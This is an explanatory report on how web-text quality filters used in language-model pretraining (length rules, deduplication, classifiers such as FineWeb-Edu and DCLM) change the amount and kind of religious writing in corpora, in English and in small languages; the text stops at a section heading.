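# Quality filters and the representation of religious, rural and fringe communities in language models

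## How do filters decide which web pages a model learns from?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text in a very large corpus. A later stage, post-training, uses example answers, ratings and written rules to shape how the model answers. Most open pretraining corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages running since 2007. Developers usually run the archive through automatic filters before training, and these discard most of it.

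Developers filter web pages because much of the web consists of advertising, menus, spam and copies of other pages, and models trained on it do worse. To select good writing, a filter needs a standard to compare pages with, usually Wikipedia, textbooks and well-liked posts on Reddit. Churches, farming towns and alternative-belief communities (people who hold spiritual, occult, health or conspiracy beliefs outside established religion and science) also publish online, often in a very different style. If filters remove their writing, models might understand these people less well, persuade them less easily or serve them less fairly. Each of these possible effects needs its own evidence, and all of them depend on what the filters do.

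### From crawl to corpus

Common Crawl releases a monthly snapshot of web pages, which it gathers by "randomly exploring and sampling URLs", according to *CCNet* (2019), an early and much-reused processing pipeline. A parish newsletter that exists only on paper is missing from the archive before any filter is applied. Developers first extract each page's text, removing the HTML code and as much of the menus and footers as they can.

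*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest recent account of how developers filter web pages. The model's developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 web snapshots and logged what each step removed.

| Step | What it removes | Share of the original documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web-address blocklist | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
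| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Internal repetition | Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% |
| Line cleaning | Pages with little left once stock phrases such as "items in cart" are gone | 2.8% |
| Language identification | Pages that do not seem to be English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Pages with many oddly capitalised or junk-like sentences | 3.7% |
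| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies | 11.5% |
| Quality and topic selection | Pages left out of the final mix | 2.6% |

About 1.2% of the documents, 3.15 billion, ended up in the training text. That figure overstates the loss of distinct writing, because the archive holds many copies of the same pages. Of the documents that survived the rules, 67% were exact copies. A blunt rule about length accounts for 40% of the removals, while quality scoring, which comes last, accounts for few.

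Language identification software guesses a page's language and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Makers of English corpora discard pages whose confidence for English is below a minimum. The minimum is 0.65 in *Olmo 3* and in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), and 0.5 in *Dolma* (2024), another open corpus. The share of pages removed depends on which filters ran earlier, so removal rates are hard to interpret without knowing the order. RefinedWeb applied the language filter early, and only 48% of documents were left afterwards, with most of the removals due to language. *Olmo 3* applied it late and lost 2.4%, presumably because earlier filters had already removed most non-English pages. For people who write in other languages, this is the decisive step. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model for which one crawl of 2.3 billion documents yielded 19.2 million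 German ones, or 0.83%, and later filtering reduced that to 3.7 million. English pages can also be removed, since heavy dialect or a mixture of languages can lower the confidence below the minimum.

The rules on length and repetition concern only a page's form. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, explains how they chose such rules for FineWeb, Hugging Face's corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They computed over 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, picked thresholds that separated the two, trained small models on the filtered text and kept the three rules that raised test scores most. These rules remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of tokens and raised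 the average score by about 1%.

These rules don't refer to subject matter, but a page's form is related to its subject. Hymns and litanies have short lines and refrains, and tables of livestock prices have hardly any punctuation. Such pages could easily fail, although this is an inference from the thresholds, not a count of rejected pages. *Olmo 3* adds a rule from the multilingual corpus MADLAD-400, one of many rules that *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists. Under this rule, a sentence of 12 or more tokens counts as questionable if over half of them begin with a capital letter. The *Olmo 3* developers drop a page when at least a fifth of its sentences break this rule or match a "cursed regex", a search pattern for known junk. They also drop pages with fewer than five sentences.

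Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, developers use a technique called MinHash. They cut each page into overlapping runs of a few words, turn the runs into a short numerical fingerprint and compare fingerprints, then keep one page from each group of matches. With FineWeb's settings, two pages whose runs overlap by a fraction *s* match with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77% at an overlap of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85.

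Removing more duplicates can make training data worse. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all 96 of their snapshots at once, they removed about 90% of a snapshot from 2013. A model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the discarded text, because the remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Text that people copy is often worth keeping. Deduplication would probably reduce the number of copies of scripture and liturgy, which many sites reproduce word for word, but it would not erase them, since one copy normally stays.

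Toxicity filters remove text judged hateful, obscene or abusive, and they vary a great deal between corpora. C4, an early corpus still in use, drops any page that contains even one word from a "bad words" list. Dolma combines rules with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. FineWeb's makers only block adult sites by web address, and the *Olmo 3* developers likewise screen addresses for banned words and parts of words. So the known errors of toxicity classifiers on religious language affect only some corpora.

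### Four ways to score quality

Developers then rank the remaining text, which is mostly readable prose. A quality filter is any rule or classifier that decides which pages are good enough to train on. Most scoring methods rely on a reference corpus, the text that a developer gives the classifier as an example of good writing.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes the best-known early filter. The developers trained a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl pages from a reference set of Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, which consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. The classifier gave each page a score between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the reference set. It used counts of the words on the page and did not measure whether the page was true, kind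 or well argued.

OpenAI did not simply cut at some score. It drew a random number for each page and kept the page if

np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score

The function on the left, from the programming library NumPy, draws from a version of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero. (In the textbook version, which starts at one, every draw would exceed the right-hand side and the rule would keep everything.) For NumPy's version with parameter α, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)^−α. Putting 1 − score in place of *x*, and 9 in place of α, gives

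chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

A page with a score of 0.2 has a chance of 1.8^−9, or about 0.5%, of being kept. The chance rises to 2.6% at 0.5 and 42% at 0.9, so a page at 0.9 is about 84 times as likely to be kept as one at 0.2. Only a perfect score guarantees a place. The developers wanted mostly high-scoring pages with a few others, and this method gave them that mix.

The parameter α matters as much as the classifier. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes it as setting how permissive the filter is. At α = 3, a page with a score of 0.2 has a 17% chance of being kept. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same kind of filter with its own classifier. That filter kept 6% of pages at α = 9 and 24% at α = 3, and the corpus's makers chose 3 because it produced a corpus of the size they needed.

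Another approach uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the words of a page an average log-probability of *L*, the perplexity is e^−*L*. A perplexity of 200 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words. Text similar to what the model was trained on tends to have low perplexity. The CCNet pipeline computes perplexity for each page and sorts pages by it, and the corpus CC-100 keeps only text with low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. That model predicts each word from the few before it. A prayer, a personal testimony or a thread about a broken baler will tend to have higher perplexity than encyclopedic prose, whatever its quality, though the size of the difference has to be measured.

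FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, replaces resemblance with a judgement of educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages on a scale that adds up points:

- One point for some basic information relevant to educational topics, even among advertisements.
- A second if the page touches on education without fitting educational standards closely. It may be superficial or disorganised.
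- A third if it suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula in a coherent way.
- A fourth if it is highly useful at or below grade-school level and clearly written, like a textbook chapter with exercises.
- A fifth if it is outstanding for teaching in primary or grade school and free of anything non-educational or complex.

Running a model of that size over the whole web would cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to reproduce its ratings, a method called distillation. They rounded the classifier's scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3. This removed about 91% of the data, leaving 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A small model trained on the remaining pages rose from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science questions, and from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

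Under the wording of the third point, a thoughtful sermon or good advice on lambing can be coherent and true and still have no place in a school curriculum. An article about the history of a religion fits the rubric well. As written, the rubric therefore favors writing *about* religion over writing *within* it, and topic counts for the filtered corpus cannot distinguish the two.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used the fourth method in *DataComp-LM* to build the DCLM corpus from a pool of 200 billion documents. This method again uses a reference corpus, but an unusual one. The examples of good writing are OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers made for training chatbots, and high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The examples of ordinary writing come from a version of RefinedWeb. A fast classifier scores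 every page based on its single words and pairs of words, and the top 10% stay. Of the original documents, 19.9% remain after the rules are applied, 13.7% after deduplication, and 1.4% after the classifier.

Li and colleagues chose this reference corpus because filtering with it produced the highest-scoring model in their comparison. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on differently filtered text and compared them on 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. Their reference texts led to a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mixture like GPT-3's and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. In a separate comparison with smaller models, perplexity filtering scored 29.0 and their method scored 30.2. They also found human judgements of quality to be of limited value in picking training text. "Quality" here, as in FineWeb's rules, has come to mean whatever raises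 scores on a set of tests. *Dolma* describes the usual filter criteria as "inherently ideological".

### Removing the bad or imitating the good

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that these classifiers mostly do not work by finding text like the reference corpus. They trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered increasingly strictly against several reference corpora. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on school science questions, but the models did not keep getting better at predicting the reference corpus itself. With strict filtering, some predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

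The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page is

P(reference) / (P(reference) + P(web))

where P(reference) is how common such a page is in the reference corpus and P(web) is how common it is on the unfiltered web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 5% of both. It scores 0.5. Another kind makes up only 0.1% of the reference corpus but a mere 0.01% of the web, and it scores 0.91. Being unlike the bulk of the web counts for as much as being like Wikipedia. Filtering therefore works largely by clearing out the bulk.

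Nait Saada and colleagues built a reference corpus large enough to train on directly by taking the top 20% of web text under an initial filter. A model trained on that corpus reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the corpus only as the reference for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1% of web text under that filter reached 53.8%.

If this finding holds for larger models, pages from minority communities need not read like an encyclopedia to survive filtering. They are still at risk when they share vocabulary or layout with the web's junk. The pages removed may not be noise, since a low classifier score is weak evidence that a page is bad. The same researchers ran a check with text they had spoiled by shuffling the words. Training on cleaner text made models better even at predicting the more heavily shuffled text, as one would expect if the cleaner text were simply better. Classifier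 scores showed no such pattern. The researchers conclude that the scores capture something closer to similarity of style or subject, and that classifier filtering is best seen as a way of aligning a corpus with the tests developers use.

### What developers publish and what they keep to themselves

In 2020 OpenAI published its sampling rule as a line of code. Large companies now rarely disclose this much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on how much they reveal. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. A group of seven that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36, while IBM scored 95, so companies choose secrecy without any technical need for it. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Where a company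 does not publish its reference texts, cutoffs and removal counts, outsiders can audit only the open filters and must infer the rest.

Open developers disclose a good deal about their filtering, and their methods are similar. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer pipeline, calls the core design of existing ones "largely homogeneous". DCLM's rules reproduce RefinedWeb's. *Olmo 3* follows DCLM closely and uses the same reference texts, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. Other developers use a corpus that has already been filtered. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) drew 52%, 48% and 21% of the text in their three stages of pretraining from FineWeb-Edu, which works out to roughly 45% of the total, and relied on the dataset makers' quality filtering. That filtering used a school-curriculum rubric from 2024, which therefore helped decide what the Italian model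 learned.

*Olmo 3* departs from its predecessors by sorting pages into 24 topics, including religion, and ranking quality within each. A sermon is therefore ranked against other religious pages rather than physics lectures. The developers discard the bottom 40% of every topic and repeat the best pages up to seven times. They set each topic's share separately, by training many tiny models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on their benchmarks. The resulting mixture gave far more space to science, mathematics and software. A topic's share can therefore shrink even if its pages score well.

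### Share, amount and authorship

A filter can raise a group's share of a corpus while cutting the amount of its text, so people who disagree about whether filters favour or harm a group are often measuring different things. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000,000 pages, of which 20,000, or 2%, are about religion. A filter keeps 100,000 pages, and 3,000 of them are about religion, so the share rises to 3%. Dividing the share after filtering by the share before gives an amplification factor of 1.5, and anything above 1 means that the filter favours the topic. The filter still removed 17,000 religious pages, or 85% of them, compared with 90% of all pages.

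Now suppose that half of the 20,000 pages came from seminaries, newspapers and reference sites, and half from small congregations and individual believers. The filter keeps 2,900 pages from the first group and 100 from the second. Religion's share of the corpus still grows by a factor of 1.5, but the share from congregations and believers falls from 1% to 0.1%. Topic labels cannot show this drop, because a page about a Pentecostal healing service may be by a member, a sociologist or someone mocking it.

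Auditing how filters affect different communities requires knowing who wrote each page. *AboutMe* (2024) uses website owners' descriptions of themselves to identify who wrote a site. It compares whose sites each filter keeps and drops under a strict cutoff, which keeps only the top 10% of scores, and a lenient one, which removes only the bottom 10%. The method misses people who don't describe themselves on a website of their own, such as a farmer who posts only in other people's comment threads.

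## Do quality filters remove English religious text?

English quality filters discard most of the religious text they process, but they discard a larger share of the text on most other subjects, so religion's share of the corpus goes up. Two audits support this, one that sorted web pages by subject and one that sorted websites by how their owners describe themselves. It is much less clear whether the surviving text comes from believers or from people writing about them, and nobody seems to have measured how much comes from each.

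### Religion's share rises while its amount falls

Corpora made from Common Crawl don't come sorted by subject or type of page. To sort them, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built WebOrganizer, a tool that gives every page one of 24 topics, for its subject, and one of 24 formats, for its style and purpose. A transcribed sermon would be "religion" by topic and "audio transcript" by format. The team drafted the categories from existing web directories, had a large Llama model label sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing the labels. They then trained two small classifiers to reproduce the large model's labels and ran them on 200 billion tokens of web text.

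The religion label includes spirituality, but it misses some religious writing because each page is labeled only with its most prominent topic. A sermon about abortion law might be labeled politics, and a church's marriage advice might be labeled social life. The topic classifier matched the large model's label on 93.5% of the pages where the large model was confident, and on 87.1% of such pages in the category with the lowest agreement.

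Wettig and colleagues scored the whole corpus with the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. For each classifier, they kept the highest-scoring pages, totaling 30 billion tokens (15% of the corpus), and trained a model on about 29 billion of those tokens. The table gives shares for those selections, with amplification factors in brackets. The last column uses a different method, explained below.

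| Topic | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM | Mixture tuned to two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% (1.7) | 5.7% (1.2) | 3.2% (0.7) |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) | 25.5% (6.1) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) | 7.1% (1.1) |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) | 9.1% (1.2) |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% (0.3) | 4.4% (0.9) | 5.1% (1.1) |
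| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) | 3.7% (0.5) |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% (0.2) | 3.8% (0.5) | 4.5% (0.6) |

FineWeb-Edu increases religion's share of the corpus, and only history, science and health grow by a larger factor. These four topics mostly replace text about leisure and business. Entertainment, sports, finance and social life together shrink from 27.7% of the corpus to 8.1%. DCLM raises religion's share only slightly. Labelling errors could obscure a change that small, but they are unlikely to produce one as large as FineWeb-Edu's.

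The amounts follow from the shares:

- before filtering: 4.8% × 200 billion = 9.6 billion religious tokens
- after FineWeb-Edu: 8.1% × 30 billion = 2.4 billion
- after DCLM: 5.7% × 30 billion = 1.7 billion

So FineWeb-Edu removes about 75% of the religious text and DCLM about 82%, where a random selection of the same size would remove 85%.

In practice the losses are probably larger, because the published corpora use stricter cutoffs. Penedo and colleagues kept about 9% of FineWeb's tokens when they made FineWeb-Edu. If religion's shares in WebOrganizer's data applied to these corpora, the filter would have cut FineWeb's roughly 720 billion religious tokens to about 105 billion, a loss of 85%. This projection is rough because a stricter cutoff could change the shares and FineWeb's earlier cleaning differs from WebOrganizer's.

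These figures also leave out an earlier round of filtering. Wettig and colleagues cut 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion by applying rules about form and removing duplicates, then labelled only what remained. If rules about short lines and repetition do throw out hymns and litanies, those texts were gone before the labelling began, and religion's share of the raw crawl could be higher than 4.8%. It could also be lower, because the same rules remove a lot of commercial junk.

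For the last column of the table, the team set the topic shares directly instead of scoring pages, using much the same tiny-model method as *Olmo 3*. They used 512 models to predict the best mixture for MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of commonsense reasoning) together. The predicted mixture cut religion to 3.2%. A selection of 30 billion tokens would then contain about 1 billion religious tokens, a tenth of the original amount.

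When Wettig and colleagues combined tuned topics and formats with FineWeb-Edu's page scores, the average over nine tests rose from 54.2% to 56.2%. This gain gives developers who want high scores on such tests a reason to cut religious text, whereas the quality filter alone gives them none. The strength of that reason is uncertain, because the mixture tuned to HellaSwag alone left religion at 4.9%, and the researchers warn that the predictions are noisy and may not transfer to larger models.

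### Church websites under older filters

*AboutMe* approaches religion through the owners of websites. Its researchers collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and grouped them into 50 clusters by the vocabulary of those pages. They then took one other page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters. Four are language identifiers. The other six judge quality:

- Four classifiers resemble GPT-3's, and each has a different reference corpus: Wikipedia, pages that Wikipedia cites, pages linked from Reddit, or a mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages.
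- One filter measures perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia.
- One is a set of rules on length, repetition and symbols that developers first used for a model called Gopher.

One cluster has "god" and "church" as its most typical words and contains 1.7% of the sites. When each filter kept only its top-scoring 10% of pages overall, three of them kept a larger share of this cluster. The language identifier fastText kept 21% of its pages, the perplexity filter 19%, and the classifier built on Wikipedia's citations 14%. FastText roughly doubled the cluster's share of the dataset, to 3.6%.

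The cluster was among the ten topics that each of the three filters retained most. The same was true of two more language identifiers, but those results mean little because their scores contain so many ties that they kept more than 90% of all pages, and their retention rates for religious sites were only a point or two above average. The cluster was not in the top ten under GPT-3's mixture, the Reddit-linked pages or Wikipedia alone. It was not among the ten most removed topics for any of the ten filters.

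The meaning of the perplexity result depends on which way the scores run, and the paper is inconsistent about that, probably because two labels in its list of cutoffs are swapped. The list gives a perplexity of at least 2,225.7 for retained pages and below 268.1 for removed ones. Read literally, this means the filter would keep the text a Wikipedia model predicts worst, the opposite of normal practice, and the 19% would then count against religious sites. According to a note elsewhere in the paper, however, the researchers reversed the scores so that higher is better. The results fit the note, since legal and university sites are among the most retained, while online shops, whose pages often consist of product names, are among the most removed.

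If so, religious sites have lower perplexity than most of the web. A prayer may still be harder to predict than an encyclopedia entry, but most pages in a web crawl are not encyclopedia entries.

The same study also grouped individuals by the roles they claim for themselves, which comes closer to measuring believers directly. fastText's strict cutoff kept 32% of pages by people who call themselves Christian, the highest share for any role. Catholics and missionaries followed at 31% and youth pastors at 29%. Because fastText was used here to identify language, these results suggest that believers' pages are easily recognized as English prose but provide little evidence about how quality filters rate them.

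The quality classifiers gave a different list, with self-described atheists among the ten most retained roles under both GPT-3's mixture (32%) and the Reddit-linked pages (31%). No comparable religious role reached either top ten. Only about a thousand sites belong to self-described atheists, and the study was not designed to compare them with believers. Still, the result hints that a reference corpus drawn from Reddit links may favor some people who write about religion over others.

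*AboutMe* also found that individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages under every quality filter. Its researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. With GPT-3's mixture, 15% of individuals' pages survived the strict cutoff, compared with 8% of organisations' pages. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many belong to shops. Individuals' advantage mostly held within topics too, except under the classifier built on Wikipedia's citations. A church member's blog may therefore be more likely to survive filtering than the church's own site, though the study gives no separate figures for religion.

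Specialised vocabulary does not necessarily lower a page's score either. Roles that a filter generally favoured tended to score even higher when their pages used more of the role's typical words, but the lowest-scoring roles did not. Religious sites do reasonably well overall, so this suggests that church language does not lower their scores under these filters, although again nobody tested religion separately.

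These results all come from older filters, each applied alone. The ten filters did not include FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, whose criteria for quality differ most from those based on Wikipedia and Reddit links.

### Writing about religion and writing by believers

FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives high scores to material suited to a school curriculum, so text about religion may well displace text by believers. WebOrganizer's format labels allow a partial test. The religious examples in the table below are based on the label definitions, but the shares cover pages on every subject, not just religious ones.

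| Format | A religious example | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | Encyclopedia entry on a saint | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
| Academic writing | Paper on church history | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.6) | 4.9% (1.8) |
| Nonfiction writing | Magazine essay on faith | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
| Personal blog | Account of a conversion | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.7) | 26.0% (1.1) |
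| Comment section | Thread on a Bible forum | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Audio transcript | Transcribed sermon | 2.5% | 1.7% (0.7) | 5.1% (2.0) |
| Creative writing | Hymn | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |
| Organisation's news | Parish announcement | 3.4% | 2.6% (0.8) | 0.6% (0.2) |
| Organisation's "about" page | A congregation's account of itself | 1.7% | 1.4% (0.9) | 0.3% (0.2) |

As suspected, FineWeb-Edu increases the share of formats that describe a subject from outside and reduces the share of those in which people speak for themselves. DCLM raises the share of blogs slightly and that of comments, transcripts and creative writing considerably more, probably because its reference corpus is conversational. But it cuts institutional writing heavily, keeping only about 3% of the text in organisations' news and "about" pages, compared with 15% of all text. If religious pages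 follow the general pattern, DCLM should keep believers' blogs at a slightly higher rate than average and very little text from parish websites.

The argument is weakest where it depends on that condition. Format is also an imperfect guide to belief, since a monk can write an encyclopedia entry and a former member of a religious group can write a bitter blog about it. To settle the question, someone would need to count religious pages by format before and after filtering.

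Nobody seems to have published such counts, although the necessary data exist. Wettig and colleagues released their corpus with its topic and format labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from Essential AI, contains 24 trillion tokens labeled by topic, format, complexity and quality, and users can select pages with simple database queries.

In the meantime, the published totals allow an estimate. Wettig and colleagues found little connection between topic and format in the unfiltered corpus, about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (each determines the other). If the two were also independent after filtering, their factors would multiply. Under FineWeb-Edu, religious blogs would have a factor of 1.7 × 0.7, or about 1.2, and religious comment sections about 0.9. Religious blogs would then make up a slightly larger share of the whole corpus but a smaller share of its religious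 text.

The same multiplication gives religious knowledge articles a factor of about 7.1, which is impossible because a selection of 15% of the corpus would then have to include 107% of those articles. Topic and format therefore cannot be independent both before and after filtering, so the figures for blogs and comments are guesses.

A firmer estimate of the minimum share of less formal religious writing that survived assumes only that religious pages had the usual mix of formats before filtering. Knowledge articles, academic writing and nonfiction writing would then have made up 12.9% of the religious text, or 1.2 billion of 9.6 billion tokens, leaving 8.4 billion in less formal formats. FineWeb-Edu kept 2.4 billion religious tokens, so even if it kept every page in the first three formats, another 1.2 billion must have come from the rest. At least 14% of the less formal religious writing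 therefore survived, close to the 15% for web text in general.

This rules out the strongest version of the displacement story, in which the filter keeps encyclopedias and papers and hardly anything else. But the limit depends heavily on the assumption. It would disappear if religious pages contained twice the usual proportion of articles, papers and essays, which is conceivable given how much commentary religions produce. The limit also doesn't apply to any single format, so religious blogs could have vanished while guides to prayer survived.

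Better counts would still not show everything filters do, because filters also choose among pages with the same topic and format. Wettig and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models on randomly chosen pages with the same proportions of topics and formats as each filter's selection. This produced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain in test scores but only 35% of DCLM's.

Perplexity on unseen ordinary web text was 12.1 for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, 12.9 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu's label proportions and 14.7 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu's actual pages. Most of the shift away from ordinary web writing therefore came from which pages were selected within each label, so the religious blogs that pass the filter are probably not typical.

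Penedo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about religion itself. They compared small models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu by their perplexity on text from many sources:

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on religion and belief systems | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Wikipedia in general | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
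| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

FineWeb-Edu made the model better at predicting encyclopedia articles on religion, though not Wikipedia in general, and worse at predicting text from places where ordinary people write. The pattern is consistent with the filter adding text about religion and removing informal text. It does not prove that believers' writing suffered, because none of the test sets consists of sermons, prayers or testimonies. The team also deliberately left any copies of the test pages in the training data, to see how well each corpus covered each source, so some of the improvement may come from FineWeb-Edu containing more copies of the religion articles.

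Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style alone in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a large model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and two similar classifiers from Nvidia gave slightly larger increases. About 6% of the pages (7% according to the paper's abstract) went from rejection to acceptance under FineWeb-Edu's usual cutoff of 3, which is a lot for a filter that keeps about 9% of its text.

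The researchers repeated the test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in every one. They report no separate figure for religion, but an effect that appears in all 26 areas very likely extends to religious pages. A testimony would therefore tend to score higher if it were retold in neutral, third-person prose, though the retelling might also remove what made it a testimony.

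Style is only part of the explanation. The rewritten pages still average only 1.49, far below 3, and most would fail as the originals did. The rewriting may also have removed material such as menus and advertisements, which would improve a page regardless of its style. The classifier also processes at most 512 tokens at once, so a long sermon's score may depend on its first few hundred words. Opening with parish notices could therefore lower the score, whatever the sermon's doctrine or tone.

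Some of the inflation starts with the ratings used to train the classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's rubric, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. Still, the classifier learned "educational value" from one language model's ratings, and human readers using the same rubric disagreed with them.

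It is therefore reasonable to infer displacement for FineWeb-Edu but not for DCLM. Newer pipelines may or may not displace religious text. *Olmo 3* used WebOrganizer's topics but not its formats, so its quality classifier ranks religious forum threads, parish notices and reference articles against one another. If that classifier behaves as DCLM's does, the parish notices would rank lowest.

### Which faiths the counts describe

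"Religion" in these audits mostly means either Christianity or all faiths combined. *AboutMe* built its clusters from vocabulary, so a cluster defined by "god" and "church" will include few websites of mosques or Hindu temples. Those sites may be scattered across other clusters, where any unfavourable treatment would go unnoticed. WebOrganizer uses one label for all faiths and spirituality. A factor of 1.7 for religion could therefore combine a factor of 2 for one tradition with 0.5 for another.

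Penedo and colleagues counted the words "muslim", "christian", "jewish", "hindu", "buddhist" and "atheist" in samples of their two corpora. "Christian" was by far the most common in both. These counts are a poor measure of religious writing, however, because many of the pages that mention "christian" or "jewish" evidently advertise dating sites. The team scored how characteristic different words were of the pages containing each term. On FineWeb pages that mention "christian", the score was 0.192 for "dating", 0.077 for "christian" itself and only 0.016 for "church". "Jewish" had an even stronger link to "dating".

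Religious terms had weaker links to dating and intimacy in FineWeb-Edu. The quality filter had removed pages that use the name of a faith to sell something, and few members of that faith would miss those pages. Anyone who measured the filter's effect by counting religious words would have recorded their removal as a loss.

In 2023 reporters at The Washington Post listed and analysed the websites in C4, Google's filtered version of a single Common Crawl snapshot. Google did not offer the corpus for download, so they used a re-creation by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, according to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. The list can show which religious sites a model might have been trained on. But it cannot show whether the filters or the web itself produced the balance between faiths, because there is no matching list for the unfiltered text. A fair test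 would label English religious pages by tradition and compare each tradition's share before and after filtering, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

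## What happens to religious text in other languages?

In many small languages, religious text makes up much or most of what web corpora contain, and nearly all the religious text that auditors have identified is Christian. This is mostly because little else in these languages is online, rather than because of filtering. In larger languages such as Arabic, the worry is again that filters remove religious text, since developers often start from filters designed for English. Nobody seems to have measured how those filters treat religious pages.

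### Corpora made mostly of scripture

In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) sorted Common Crawl pages into 498 languages. Two of the researchers then divided the languages between them and inspected 20 documents from each. They found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages (28%), text from the Jehovah's Witnesses in 37 and text from the Latter-day Saints in 2. A language can appear in more than one count.

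The true numbers may be higher, because the auditors' instructions made notes such as "100% Bible" optional. The auditors also did not speak most of the languages, so they might have missed Buddhist or Muslim texts, whereas verse numbers and familiar names make a Bible chapter easy to recognise in any language. This could partly explain why the audit lists no religion other than Christianity.

The auditors left the religious text in place. They dropped 79 languages, mainly because the text was mostly noise or amounted to no more than 20 documents, and they wanted to avoid overstating how multilingual the corpus was. Languages represented by a single book raise a similar concern, but the auditors kept them and acknowledged the skew towards religious text as a limitation.

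Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern on a larger scale in *FineWeb2*, which extended their English pipeline to 1,868 combinations of language and script. They labelled the most common websites in the small corpora and found that 1,320 of the combinations, about 70%, drew more than half their documents from Bible sites or Wikipedia, mostly from Bible sites. Their list of about 40 Bible sites includes the official sites of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints but no sites from religions other than Christianity. The figure therefore measures Christian publishing and Wikipedia together, rather than religion in general.

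At least 846 of these 1,320 corpora have 1,000 documents or fewer, since only 474 of all 1,868 have more. Standard Arabic, by comparison, has 62 million. Scripture is therefore a small part of FineWeb2, but it may be nearly everything a model learns from in a particular small language.

Web text in mid-sized languages such as Slovak has other problems. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had an AI agent search FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents for systematic defects. A native speaker's labels confirmed a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the corpus, as well as adult spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak. Religious text does not appear among the findings, but a search for bad pages in the corpus would not show whether good religious pages were missing.

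### Why missionary translations dominate

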